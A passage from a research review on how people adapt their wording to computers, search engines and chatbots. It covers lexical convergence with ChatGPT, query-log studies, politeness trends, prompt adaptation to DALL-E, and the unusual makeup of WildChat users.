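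Blevins acknowledges that the conversations all come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, and that the human comparisons are only in English. The equal scores for users in other languages therefore have no matching human baseline. The users also weren't randomly assigned to talk to ChatGPT or a person, and the two groups talked about different things.

The measure has a further problem when one side writes much longer messages. A little algebra turns the formula into:

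Conv(B→A, t) = P(a does not show t) × [P(b shows t given a shows t) − P(b shows t given a does not)]

The part in square brackets is how much A's use of the feature changes B's reply. The score shrinks as A uses the feature more often. If 98% of ChatGPT's messages contained a preposition, a user's score for prepositions could never exceed .02, however closely the user followed ChatGPT. Long messages contain nearly every kind of function word, and messages in the ChatGPT conversations tend to be long. The 5,000 English ChatGPT conversations contain more than ten times as much text as the 5,000 Ubuntu ones, with the same average number of turns. The low limit on users' scores could hide some copying. It could also explain part of the gap between ChatGPT and its users, because users write shorter messages, which makes the limit on ChatGPT's score higher.

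The problem with negations has the opposite effect, because it counts copying by ChatGPT as copying by users. Nobody knows how far these two errors cancel out. The matching scores are good evidence that users don't copy ChatGPT several times as much as they copy people, which is the difference participants showed with "seat". But the scores can't rule out a modest difference either way.

Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, used a different method on 1,319 longer English conversations with GPT-4o. They counted how often each message used ten types of function word and scored how similar a user's message was to the GPT-4o message before it. They then compared the same user message with a GPT-4o message from some other conversation. Users' messages were more similar to those of their own GPT-4o by .037. GPT-4o's messages were more similar to those of their own user by .068,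 or 1.8 times as much. (These figures look like Blevins's but measure something else.)

Blevins found no consistent trend over the course of a conversation, but Chen and colleagues found that users gradually became more similar to GPT-4o, by about .004 per turn. The change came only from first-person pronouns like "I" and "me" and second-person pronouns like "you". It was also slight, and users' similarity to GPT-4o rose in barely half of the conversations. Blevins points out that the findings are compatible, because someone who copies a little at every turn can grow steadily more similar to their partner without copying at a higher rate.

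Some of this growing similarity may not be copying. Users said "I" less as conversations went on, and GPT-4o rarely says it. But the researchers found the same decline in recorded phone calls between strangers, so people may just talk about themselves less as a conversation goes on. The strangers on the phone also became less similar over time, but this doesn't show that people copy chatbots more than people, because spoken phone turns are very different from typed messages. Chen and colleagues say that researchers would need typed conversations between humans to separate the two.

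Short conversations with a definite goal may give people little chance to copy. In *Mind the Style* (2026), people used a chatbot for a navigation task. The chatbot's style had no clear effect on the length of their messages or their general style, though they did converge with it on a few specific features.

### Does belief in the machine's ability explain the change?

In 2011, people copied computers more than humans, but in 2026 they seemed to copy ChatGPT about as much as they copy each other. *A model of rational interlocutors* suggests that people in the older experiments copied computers more because they thought computers were poor listeners. Few people think that of current chatbots, so the extra copying should shrink.

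The paper puts the underlying idea in a formula. In its simplest form, a speaker who wants to convey a meaning m chooses the wording u that makes this product largest:

P(partner recovers m from u) × P(u)

P(u) is how readily the speaker would use that wording with this partner anyway. Suppose a speaker would say "bench" 85% of the time and "seat" 15% of the time. Their partner has just said "seat", so the speaker is sure the partner knows the word. "Seat" therefore scores 1 × .15 = .15, while "bench" scores .85 multiplied by the chance that the partner understands it. The speaker should switch to "seat" only if they think that chance is below about 18%.

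Participants who had just seen a computer understand "bench" twice can hardly have thought it was that unlikely to understand the word again, so belief alone doesn't seem to explain the copying. But priming makes "seat" come to mind more easily, which would raise its .15, and then a much smaller doubt about the computer would be enough to make people choose "seat". If speakers trusted their partner to understand anything, only priming would lead them to copy, so people should copy a capable chatbot about as much as they copy a person.

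Several results suggest that people's beliefs about a partner affect how they adapt to it. People copied the "basic" computer more than the "advanced" one, although the two behaved identically. *A model of rational interlocutors* also describes a 2021 study in which Mandarin speakers copied a child and a non-native adult more than a native adult, so the effect isn't limited to machines. In *Human Alignment*, people played a word game in which they tried to agree on the same word with either a person or a language model, and their beliefs about their partner affected how they adapted.

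Some results fit less neatly. The robotic voice in the grammar experiments lowered people's opinion of the computer without making them copy it more. In a 2025 study by Li, also described in *A model of rational interlocutors*, speakers copied a partner's sentence structure less when they believed the partner was artificial. If they had thought AI understood just as well as a human, they should have copied both equally. They may have thought AI understood better, or they may have cared less about its approval, as accommodation theory would allow.

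Blevins prefers an explanation based on fluency. On this account, once a chatbot writes coherently enough, people converge with it through the same unconscious processes as they do with each other, whatever they believe about it. Bhatt and Rios (2021) studied less coherent chatbots and did find that people accommodated them differently from humans. The WildChat logs can't separate the fluency explanation from one based on perceived ability, because the two qualities tend to improve together and the logs don't record what users thought ChatGPT could understand.

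The results may also conflict less than they seem, because the studies measured different things. The 2011 experiments measured a conspicuous choice between two names, which is where audience design should matter most. Blevins's main result concerns small grammatical words, where even the older experiments would lead us to expect belief to have little effect. The nouns are a closer comparison, but part of their score reflects shared topics, since two partners discussing a file will both say "file". The obvious test is to repeat the "bench" and "seat" game with a current language model, tell participants that it is a person, an old program or a new chatbot, and ask how much they expect it to understand. Until then, changing beliefs are a plausible but unestablished explanation for the difference between 2011 and 2026.

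### Equal convergence, different ways of speaking

People may talk to chatbots quite differently even if they copy them as much as they copy each other. Blevins's measure subtracts how often a person uses a feature overall, so it can't detect a change in that overall rate. Suppose 80% of someone's messages to a friend contain a personal pronoun, rising to 84% just after the friend has used one, and that the figures with a chatbot are 40% and 44%. The convergence score is .04 in both cases, although the person's messages to the chatbot are half as likely to contain a pronoun.

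In a 1991 experiment by Susan Brennan, described by Branigan and colleagues, people typed questions to a partner they believed to be either a computer or a person. In both cases, a person following a script wrote the answers. People used fewer personal pronouns with the "computer" and acknowledged its answers less. Their expectations also led them to ask it shorter questions at first, but both groups matched the length of their partner's answers, and this removed the difference by the second half of the conversation.

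Later research on politeness and grammar in messages to chatbots is therefore compatible with Blevins's result. People and AI systems can also talk about the same thing in different ways. In *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a study of 148,484 conversations with AI from mainland China and Hong Kong, the partners converged in meaning about 77% of the time but diverged in language about 57% of the time.

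Copying a word is usually harmless for preference learning. Someone who types "sofa" because the chatbot did has only reworded their request and still wants the same piece of furniture. But a developer could mistake the copying for a preference for the word "sofa".

Copying a machine's words could do more damage if people also adopted its framing of their problem. *A model of rational interlocutors* describes experiments by Zhang and Cai (2026) in which a partner referred to a doctor as "the white coat", and speakers then began to describe other people by their clothes instead of their jobs. Those partners were people, but a chatbot might have a similar effect. If it replies to someone with an ailing parent by listing "relocation factors", the person may ask next about housing costs and never get back to the parent. The picture games can't show whether this happens, because the picture on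 the screen determined what each participant had to say.

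## What did search engines teach people to type?

People shaped their questions to suit information systems before search engines existed. Robert Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, describes how a need changes on its way to a library's reference desk. Taylor, a library director, interviewed librarians and information specialists about how they work out what people are after, and divided the process into four stages:

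1. The *visceral need* is a vague dissatisfaction that the person may be unable to put into words.
2. The *conscious need* is a rambling mental description of the problem, which the person might try out on a colleague.
3. The *formalized need* is a clear statement of the question.
4. The *compromised need* is the question as the person presents it to the system, "recast in anticipation of what the files can deliver".

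The person with the ailing parent might start with a feeling of unease after each phone call home. The unease becomes confused thoughts about their father's health, their job and their guilt about staying put. Stated clearly, their question is "Should I move nearer to my father now that he's ill?" But a search engine finds web pages, and no web page is about their father. So they type "pros cons moving cities", because a page on that probably exists.

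Taylor's compromise can mean rewording a question or substituting a different one, and the librarians' stories include clear cases of substitution. One person asked for a copy of the magazine *Aviation Week* but needed material for a company proposal on commercial aviation. Another wanted to check that a certain place existed, and the librarian ended up searching for information on rat repellents. Nobody could have worked out these needs from the requests alone. The librarians discovered them by asking why the person wanted the information, and Taylor observes that people who can't define what they want can often explain why they need it.

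How much people compromise depends partly on how they see the listener. Taylor thought that people who accepted a librarian as a colleague would bring a less finished question, while others treated the librarian as part of the machinery. "For most people, I am the information system," one librarian said. Taylor also suspected that some people asked narrow questions because they were ashamed of not knowing more, which could happen with any listener. He doesn't say how often any of this happened, and librarians may remember the strangest cases best.

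### Guessing the right word

Even someone who knows exactly what they want has to guess which words the system will recognise. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication*, studied the words people spontaneously chose for things in five areas where they might use a computer. In every area, two people favoured the same word less than 20% of the time. If a designer allowed only one word for each thing, users' first guesses would fail 80–90% of the time in many common situations. The researchers proposed letting the system accept many words for each thing, which improved success several-fold.

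In the "bench" and "seat" experiments, people could copy the word the computer had just used, but an empty search box gives them no word to copy. Someone searching for advice on "moving cities" may miss a good article on "relocating", even though they have clearly described what they want.

### What the query logs show

On 16 September 1997, about 211,000 people sent just over a million queries to Excite, then a major search engine. *Searching the Web* (Spink, Wolfram and colleagues, 2001) found that the average query had 2.4 words, excluding repeats and empty queries. Nearly 60% had only one or two. *Real life, real users, and real needs* (Jansen, Spink and Saracevic, 2000) found almost the same average in an earlier sample of 51,473 Excite queries.

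Queries to older retrieval systems averaged between 7 and 15 words. But professional searchers often used those systems, so the gap between these queries and web queries may reflect the searchers as much as the systems. Some people brought habits from one system to another. The Excite log contains 914 uses of a SEARCH command that Excite didn't support, which Spink and colleagues attribute to experience with other search engines and library catalogues.

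Queries also have unusual grammar. *The Linguistic Structure of English Web-Search Queries* (Barr, Jones and Regelson, 2008) labelled the parts of speech in a sample of Yahoo queries from 2006. Nouns and names made up 71% of the words and verbs only 2.4%. Of 222 queries classified by hand, about 70% were noun phrases such as "free mp3s", 8% were "word salad" such as "mp3s free", and one was a question.

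Barr and colleagues suggest reading many queries as sentences with the beginning missing. "Free mp3s" is plainly a rewording of something like "where can I get free mp3s?" But without the rest of the sentence, some words become ambiguous. "Rent" could be a noun or a verb, and the people labelling each word's part of speech agreed on every word in only 65% of queries.

Pang and Kumar (2011), in *Search in the Lost Sense of "Query"*, found that questions made up only 1.8% of Yahoo searches but became more common over a year. If experience taught people to type keywords, questions should have become rarer. To check whether people were just looking for different things, Pang and Kumar compared searches that led to clicks on the same page, and the share phrased as questions still rose, by about 0.07 percentage points a month from a base of around 4%. People who asked questions also had to go further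 down the list of results to find the page they clicked, so they weren't turning to questions because questions worked better.

Judging from these logs, search engines probably rewarded a terse style that the public was already using by 1997, when web search was only a few years old. The logs don't show people gradually learning this style. Like chat logs, they also include no comparison with how people write to each other, so we can't tell from them how much of the terseness was adaptation.

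### Keywords and questions for the same task

White, Richardson and Yih (2015) compared keywords with questions in *Questions vs. Queries in Informational Search Tasks*. They took 103 logged searches in which the person seemed to want something specific, and wrote a short description of each task. One read, in part, "You are reviewing some linear algebra materials and encounter the rule of standard form." Paid workers then wrote keywords, a question for a search engine, or a question for anyone. The researchers ran all of these queries through two search engines, and other workers judged how well the top three results suited the task.

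| What people wrote | Median time to think of it | Median total time | Relevance, engine A | Relevance, engine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 3.6 seconds | 14.6 seconds | .471 | .493 |
| A question for a search engine | 5.0 seconds | 21.7 seconds | .465 | .487 |
| A question for anyone | 3.0 seconds | 16.5 seconds | .462 | .497 |

The small differences in relevance were not statistically significant. Keywords therefore saved time without making the results worse, so using them was sensible.

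The two kinds of question were worded almost identically, yet people took about two seconds longer to think of one for a search engine. White and colleagues suggest that people were trying to choose words that would appear on relevant pages but not on irrelevant ones. If so, people adapted to the search engine even when their finished questions barely showed it.

The experiment can't show whether people never search for some of the things they want, because every task came from a query someone had already typed into a search engine.

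### Suggestions and results that shape the next query

Autocomplete suggests ways to finish a query, usually based on what other people have typed. Someone who starts typing "should I move" may see "should I move to another city" and select it. The search engine can then count that selection towards the phrase's popularity, which makes it more likely to suggest the phrase to the next person. Autocomplete is less likely to suggest unusual wants, because fewer people have typed them.

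*On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion* (Mitra, Shokouhi and colleagues, 2014) measured how people used autocomplete suggestions in 1.6 million Bing queries. People used suggestions near the top of the list much more often than those further down. They were most likely to use one after typing about half the query, and 38% of uses came just after they finished a word.

This pattern could mean that people choose whatever is at the top. But Bing is also designed to put the most likely completion first, so people may be choosing what they were about to type anyway. The log can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't record how people would have finished their queries without suggestions. An experiment that hid suggestions from some users at random could measure how much they change what people type.

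Search results influence the next query too. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), one participant described pasting in all the relevant terms and then looking for more precise ones. The participant refined the query more when the answer was longer. Search engines also learn from clicks, which affects what later users see. Pang and Kumar found that during the year, the pages people clicked moved up the rankings, where more people would notice them.

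### Does a short query mean a lost want?

Average query length is poor evidence that people leave out what they want, because someone who types "ebay" to get to eBay has left nothing out. White and colleagues had judges classify the first query in each of 1,000 search sessions, and 54% were attempts to reach a particular website.

People can also express what they want over several queries. About half of Excite's users entered more than one distinct query. Of the changes they made, 42% added words and 26% removed them, so people narrowed their searches more often than they broadened them. The person with the ailing parent might follow "pros cons moving cities" with "moving closer to elderly parents". A researcher who analysed only the first query would wrongly conclude that they never mentioned the parent. The other half entered just one query, and the log doesn't show whether they found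 what they needed or gave up.

A searcher also chooses from a list of results, and that choice can reveal an interest the query didn't mention. For example, someone who types "pros cons moving cities" may skip the general articles and open one about caring for an ageing parent.

Search engines can use such clicks in two ways. Suppose 1,000 people type those four words, 700 open a general list and 200 open the article about parents. The engine can show both pages near the top. It can also link different queries that lead to the same page. If people who type "should I live nearer my sick dad" also open the article about parents, the engine can treat the two queries as related even though they share no words. This helps with the vocabulary problem, because users supply the alternative words and designers don't have to list them. Pang and Kumar likewise treated clicks on the same page as a sign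 that people wanted similar things.

Clicks are imperfect evidence. People can click only on pages that exist and that the engine shows them, and they are more likely to click on those near the top. They may also wander from their original purpose, which is why Pang and Kumar counted only clicks on the first ten results. Some people click strategically, to influence later recommendations. White and colleagues' judges could see both the clicks and the rest of the session, but they reached only "fair" agreement about what people were trying to do (0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

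Clicks also show how common each goal is among people who type the same words, but not which goal a new user has. A search engine can deal with this by offering several kinds of page, while a chatbot that gives a single answer has to guess or ask. A contractor comparing two chatbot answers to "pros cons moving cities" usually has no record of what the person who typed it would have clicked.

### From the search box to AI search

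By 2025, people were sending much longer requests to AI search tools than to ordinary search engines. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) studied more than 250,000 queries to Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. Queries averaged 17 words on its paper-finding tool and 37 on its question-answering tool, compared with about 5 on Semantic Scholar, an ordinary academic search engine. Asta's averages are high partly because some users pasted in whole paragraphs from their drafts.

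About 11% of Asta queries also specified the quality or type of publication, compared with 3% on Semantic Scholar, and 5% specified dates, compared with 2%. People asked Asta for ideas more often too, such as a cheap way to build rapid antigen tests. Researchers presumably wanted good, recent papers and new ideas before Asta existed, so they may have left some of what they wanted out of their older queries. But they could have got these things in other ways, for example by setting a date filter or thinking up the ideas themselves. They may also have picked Asta for their harder questions.

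The same problem affects comparisons between chatbots and general web search. *The New Shape of Search* (2026), which tracked the same people across both, found that they usually visited other web pages after a search but before turning to an AI assistant, so they may have more to say by the time they reach the assistant. Google claims in *AI Mode U.S. Insights* (2026) that queries in its AI Mode are three times as long as traditional ones, but the claim rests on internal data and doesn't settle whether people ask the same questions in both.

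Queries to ordinary search engines are also getting longer. On Semantic Scholar, the average rose from 4.8 words in 2022 to more than 6 in 2025, which Haddad and colleagues think may come from people's experience with AI tools. Tubefilter (2026) reports that searches of six to nine words are the fastest-growing group in data from the research firms Datos and SparkToro. AI may well have sped up the change, but Pang and Kumar saw people moving towards typing questions more than a decade before ChatGPT.

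People now have another reason to type questions. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) tested Google with real questions and with keywords taken from the same questions. Google showed an AI-written summary for 86% of the questions and 77% of the keyword versions. In White and colleagues' experiment, the choice between keywords and a question had made no measurable difference to result quality, but it now affects how often people get an AI-written summary.

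### Do keyword habits carry over?

Many people still type keywords into AI systems. Although queries to Asta were longer on average, keywords remained the most common style on both of its tools, even among people who had made more than ten queries. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) examined 1,000 real queries to a Danish system that looks up documents and uses a language model to write an answer. About 40% were keywords, 9% were single words and only 21% were well-formed sentences. The median query was 5.5 words long, compared with 19 for one set of artificial queries that GPT-5.2 wrote for the study. A developer who tested the system only on those artificial queries would get a misleading picture of its users.

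People may type keywords out of habit, but also because a tool looks like a search box. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) covers 3,847 queries to an AI legal assistant. The median query was 117 characters long, enough for a sentence or two, but some people typed only "rent" or "divorce". A tenant facing eviction and a landlord with an unpaid bill could both type "rent", and they would need very different advice.

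Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025), in *Trapped by Expectations*, looked for signs of old habits in how people prompt ChatGPT. They gave 450 people tasks such as ranking three diets and asked how often they used search engines, voice assistants and chatbots. Heavy users of search engines wrote in a more structured, less conversational way and changed their prompts little, while frequent users of voice assistants preferred commands. When ChatGPT fell short of expectations, people wrote more detailed prompts. This fits the idea that people bring habits from older systems, but people who like terse language may also use search engines more. The researchers also required at least four prompts, which would have pushed some people to say more than they normally would.

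Some people switch styles easily. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, two participants said they used keywords for web search and full questions for a chatbot, and seven others did the same without saying so. These people use keywords specifically for search engines, much as people may use slow, clear speech specifically for Alexa.

Chatbots also write some of the keywords for users. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, donated by 613 people. Nearly 80% of users' prompts were longer than 20 words, while almost all the web queries that the chatbots wrote from them were under 15 words. The chatbots also took words for their queries from earlier in the conversation.

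The person with the ailing parent can therefore describe the whole situation and leave the chatbot to turn it into keywords. If they still type "pros cons moving cities" out of habit, the chatbot can't take the parent into account when it searches.

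## How do people word requests to chatbots, and does practice change them?

Keywords suited search engines, but a chatbot can read whole sentences. In customer service, people type to both human agents and chatbots, so researchers can compare the messages to find out whether people write to chatbots as they would to a person.

### Messages to agents and messages to chatbots

Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared customers' messages to human agents with messages to chatbots built on large language models. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. The two sets differed by less than 1% on informativeness, clarity and strength of emotion, and none of those differences was statistically significant.

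Customers were therefore blunter and less careful with chatbots, but seem to have told them just as much. Zhang and Yu illustrate the blunt style with a request for help finding flights and a hotel for a trip to Paris, shortened to "paris next month. flights hotels?" A travel agent would still know what the customer wants, so the short version only rewords the request.

The size of the difference is hard to judge, because the chats are private and Zhang and Yu give only relative figures. A 14.5% gap in politeness would be about 0.3 points on the five-point scale if messages to chatbots averaged 2, and about 0.6 if they averaged 4. Zhang and Yu also describe messages to chatbots as shorter, but length isn't one of the six qualities they scored. They don't describe assigning customers to human agents or chatbots at random, so the customers who reached a human may have had different problems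 or been more polite to begin with.

Other researchers have changed only what people believe about their partner. Zhang and Yu describe a 2024 study in which Gnewuch and colleagues examined a service where bots and human agents shared the work. When customers knew humans were involved, they wrote longer messages with more complex sentences, mainly because they cared what impression they made.

Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, gave 27 programming students two tutoring sessions by text chat. They told the students that one tutor was human and the other an AI, but the same person wrote the replies in both sessions. Some students said they had chatted more casually with the "human" and been more direct and explicit with the "AI", because they expected the two tutors to differ in how well they understood questions. The researchers didn't measure this difference in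 the messages, but the students' accounts suggest that people can be curt with a machine and still take more trouble to spell things out.

People also differ a great deal in how they write to the same assistant. Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, analysed 30 chats in which people cooked from a recipe with help from what seemed to be an automated assistant. In 16 chats, people wrote little more than they had to, often just "next". In seven they were polite and appreciative, and in six they asked a lot of questions. In the remaining chat, the person thanked, praised and apologised to the assistant.

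These styles can affect the replies people get. Elsweiler and colleagues had language models play both the cook and the assistant in 18,000 simulated chats. Replies to the style with many questions were up to 90% longer than replies to the clipped style and contained up to 38% more pieces of information. Some of that difference must come from the questions themselves, not their tone. But a cook who types "next" out of habit may miss advice they would have liked.

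### Training a system for blunter messages

When a company trains a chatbot on customers' old chats with human agents, customers will write to the chatbot differently from how they wrote to the agents. Zhang and Yu tested how much this affects a model's ability to identify, from a customer's first message, which of a fixed list of problems they have. They trained a small language model on about 13,000 messages to human agents and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots.

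They also had Claude rewrite the training messages in two styles, one terse and rude, the other formal and elaborate. Compared with training on the originals alone, training on all three sets made the model 2.9% more accurate, while training on only the terse set made it 2.6% less accurate and training on only the formal set made it 1.8% less accurate.

Oddly, the terse versions didn't help, even though they were supposed to resemble messages to chatbots. One reason may be that Claude exaggerated the style. Its terse versions scored 12.8% lower than the originals for vocabulary and 15.8% lower for grammar, whereas real messages to chatbots scored only about 1.4% and about 5% lower than messages to agents. Zhang and Yu conclude that a model needs training on a variety of styles. That may be right, but the combined set also had three times as many examples as any of the others, so the experiment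 doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

Zhang and Yu then left the model unchanged and had Claude rewrite customers' blunter messages to read like messages to a human agent. This lowered accuracy by 1.9%. They suggest that the rewriting obscured subtle clues about what the customer needed.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

Zhang and Yu think people may be blunt with chatbots because they see chatbots as less sensitive to manners or less able to pick up nuance. If people were blunt mainly because they doubted that chatbots could pick up nuance, they should have become more polite as chatbots improved.

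*How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 messages that people sent to ChatGPT in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. All were in English and came from conversations that users had chosen to share through a public link. Language models labelled the messages, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels.

| Type of message | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for a task that name the action | 62.9% | 48.0% |
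| The same, in opening messages only | 67.6% | 55.4% |
| Requests with a politeness marker, such as "please" or "hello" | 16.2% | 10.9% |
| Requests phrased as a command | 34.1% | 28.0% |
| Requests that are only a fragment or pasted text | 8.2% | 16.7% |

Politeness therefore fell while ChatGPT became much more capable. This fits the idea that people leave out polite words because a machine has no feelings to hurt, however capable they think it is. However, Elsweiler and colleagues cite a study in which people said they were more polite to more advanced AI systems.

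The largest change was that people named the action they wanted less often. A user who once wrote "translate this to English" might now write only "to English", or paste an essay into ChatGPT without saying whether to correct it or comment on it. Informational questions, such as "who wrote this song", stayed at about a third of requests. Šekrst and Karlić point out that people can't shorten these in the same way, because "in French" doesn't convey the question "how do you say this in French?"

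Part of the change comes from follow-up messages such as "try again", which rely on the earlier conversation and were more common in the 2025 sample. But the share of opening messages that named the action also fell, by about 12 percentage points. The two samples had only 296 and 251 opening messages, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 20 points.

Šekrst and Karlić think people now specify less because they trust ChatGPT to infer more. People often hint to be polite, since "the music is too loud" is gentler than "turn the music down". In the ChatGPT messages, however, hints became more common while politeness became rarer, so they argue that people were hinting to save effort. This makes sense only if the listener is good at working out the request. Such trust would be partly justified, since *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that larger language models come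 closer to human readings of what a message implies.

The explanation is plausible, but the messages don't record what anyone believed about ChatGPT. People may instead have stopped bothering with full sentences once chatting to it became routine. People who share their conversations may also write differently from those who don't.

Enthusiasts seem to have moved the other way on the same measures. Šekrst and Karlić found this in a preliminary sample from online communities where people discuss how to write prompts, including the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. Members of these communities treat prompt-writing as a craft, and they may post only the prompts they have worked hardest on.

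Leaving the verb out of a request is just rewording if the conversation makes the verb obvious. A pasted essay with no instruction is harder to classify. It isn't substitution, because the writer hasn't asked for something other than what they want, but nobody else can tell whether they wanted corrections or criticism.

### Why a better system can also draw longer requests

In other circumstances, people write more for a better system. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, showed 1,893 people a picture and asked them to reproduce it by describing it to an image generator. Each person had at least ten attempts and could win a bonus for a close match. The researchers randomly assigned people to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which one they were using.

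People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and the gap widened over successive attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up almost the same share of words in both groups, which suggests that the extra words were description rather than padding.

DALL-E 3 users also produced closer matches. To find out why, Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. This closed about half of the gap between the two groups. The other half came from the prompts people had adapted to DALL-E 3, and those prompts gave no measurable benefit on DALL-E 2. The whole gap was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation. But because the assignment was random and blind, the experiment is good evidence that people adapt their wording to what a system can do, even when nobody tells them what that is.

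A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. This cut DALL-E 3's advantage by 58%, because GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. Software that rephrased people's requests also made the results worse in Zhang and Yu's experiment.

The longer image prompts are compatible with the shorter ChatGPT requests. ChatGPT can often infer that someone who pastes in an essay wants feedback on it, but an image generator can't infer what is in a picture it hasn't received. As systems improve, people may leave out what the system can infer and add details it has become able to use. The length of a request is therefore a poor measure of how much its writer trusts the system.

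### Do individuals change, or do new users arrive?

Jahani and colleagues followed the same people, but only for about 20 minutes. Šekrst and Karlić compared different people at the start and end of a two-year period in which ChatGPT gained a great many users. They acknowledge that this comparison can't show whether any one person changed.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that most of the sample would be new to it. A simple random sample would have contained very few heavy users, so they sampled roughly equal numbers of people who used it on one day, two days and so on up to 50 or more.

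Hicke and Tomlinson used average sentence length as a rough measure of how complex people's messages were. It rose by 6–10% over the time a person used Copilot. Changes across the whole population of users over the same period were about three times as large, and differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large.

Most of the overall change in how people wrote to Copilot came from new users. People who first tried it late in the period wrote differently from those who had started earlier, even though neither group had had much practice. Heavy users also wrote differently from other users, starting with their earliest conversations. Someone who looked only at the monthly averages would have mistaken this change in who was using Copilot for people learning to write to it.

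Comparisons between experienced users and beginners can mislead in the same way. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Economic Index that people who have used its chatbot Claude for longer attempt higher-value tasks and are more likely to get a successful response. It attributes this to the habits and strategies they have developed. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, people with at least six months' experience succeed more often than newer users even after Anthropic controls for the task, model, country and use case. But people who are good with Claude from the start may also be more likely to keep using it, and those controls don't account for this. Experienced users would then do better even if nobody had learned anything.

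### How quickly phrasing settles

Average sentence length is a crude measure because a person could change their phrasing completely without affecting it. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examines phrasing directly in 139,535 conversations from 7,955 WildChat users. It uses a version of the log that separates the task in each opening message from the words around it. In "please write a Python program", for example, the task is "write a Python program" and the phrasing is "please". Users can't have picked up the phrasing of an opening message from an earlier reply in the same conversation.

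The researchers used a language model to turn each piece of text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that they could calculate a distance between any two pieces. The distance is 0 for identical texts. They counted a phrasing as new if it was more than 0.125 away from every kind that the user had tried before, and they counted new tasks in the same way. For the 2,032 most regular users, the averages after *i* conversations closely followed two formulas:

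kinds of task ≈ 0.645 × i + 0.898

kinds of phrasing ≈ 1.004 × ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450

People kept bringing new tasks to the chatbot but phrased them in the same few ways. After 5 conversations, the average user had tried about four kinds of task and two kinds of phrasing. After 20, they had tried nearly 14 kinds of task but only three or four kinds of phrasing. The pattern held when the researchers used a stricter or looser threshold for what counted as new.

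Zhu and colleagues found that each user's phrasing became more consistent over time, but the differences between users didn't shrink, as we would expect if practice taught people the best way to write to a chatbot. The researchers suggest that a chatbot gives a passable answer to almost anything, so people get little sign that another wording would have worked better.

Early phrasing also predicted later phrasing. Among users who wrote "please" in at least one of their first five conversations, the word appeared in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a lasting effect of those first conversations, but these users may already have been in the habit of saying "please". The researchers tried to rule this out with a statistical model that gives each user a baseline tendency to use the word. But whether someone wrote "please" early on is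 also fixed for each user, so the model can't separate a habit formed in the first five conversations from one the person already had. The researchers acknowledge that they can't establish causes from the log.

People who have settled into a way of wording requests may start experimenting again when they meet a new model. WildChat first offered GPT-3.5 and later added GPT-4, and 246 users had more than three conversations with each. These users opened their last few GPT-3.5 conversations in very similar ways, but the openings of their first few GPT-4 conversations differed from those by about as much as a new user's early attempts differ from each other.

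These users may also have saved different tasks for GPT-4, which could have affected their phrasing, since Zhu and colleagues found that phrasing depends on the task. Phrasing differed most in requests for social and emotional support, where the gap from a user's other phrasing was nearly twice what random groups of conversations would produce. The same person may therefore write to a chatbot differently about an ailing parent than about a spreadsheet.

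### WildChat's unusual users

Much of what researchers know about individual chatbot users comes from WildChat, but Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users are far from typical. They compared what people used WildChat and Copilot for, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two groups divide their conversations among topics in the same proportions and rises as the proportions differ more. WildChat users resembled heavy Copilot users (0.19) more than light ones (0.28). The same was true when the researchers sorted conversations by purpose instead of topic (0.26 for heavy users and 0.34 for light users).

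WildChat's light users also had unusual interests. Programming made up 14.5% of their conversations and creative writing 21.6%, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% for light users of Copilot. WildChat's light users hardly ever asked about travel, and they asked about home and car repairs about a quarter as often as Copilot's did. Hicke and Tomlinson think this is probably because people reached WildChat through Hugging Face, which attracts developers.

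Some WildChat users also look more like programs than people. In the larger WildChat release that Hicke and Tomlinson used, 39% of conversations begin with a 500-character block that appears in at least 100 conversations. The most common block, found in about 200,000 conversations, is an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a game's group chat. Most of the common blocks appeared in bursts after September 2024, too late to affect Zhu and colleagues' data, which end in May 2024. The second most common, a request for descriptions to feed into the image generator Midjourney, wasn't limited to those bursts. Anyone who pastes in the same saved prompt every day will seem to have very settled phrasing.

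Copilot is also an imperfect standard, because it was part of a search engine and most of its conversations at the start of the study were simple look-ups. Some of the contrast with WildChat may reflect how people use a search engine's chatbot rather than how most people use chatbots. Even so, people's habits appear to change slowly in both logs, so that finding doesn't depend on WildChat alone.

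The skew matters more to developers than to linguists. An assistant trained on WildChat would learn from many requests for code and stories and few about holidays or broken boilers, and it would learn most from people who already find chatbots useful. People who tried a chatbot once, didn't know how to ask for what they needed and never returned contribute very little data to any log.

### Do people ask chatbots for different things?

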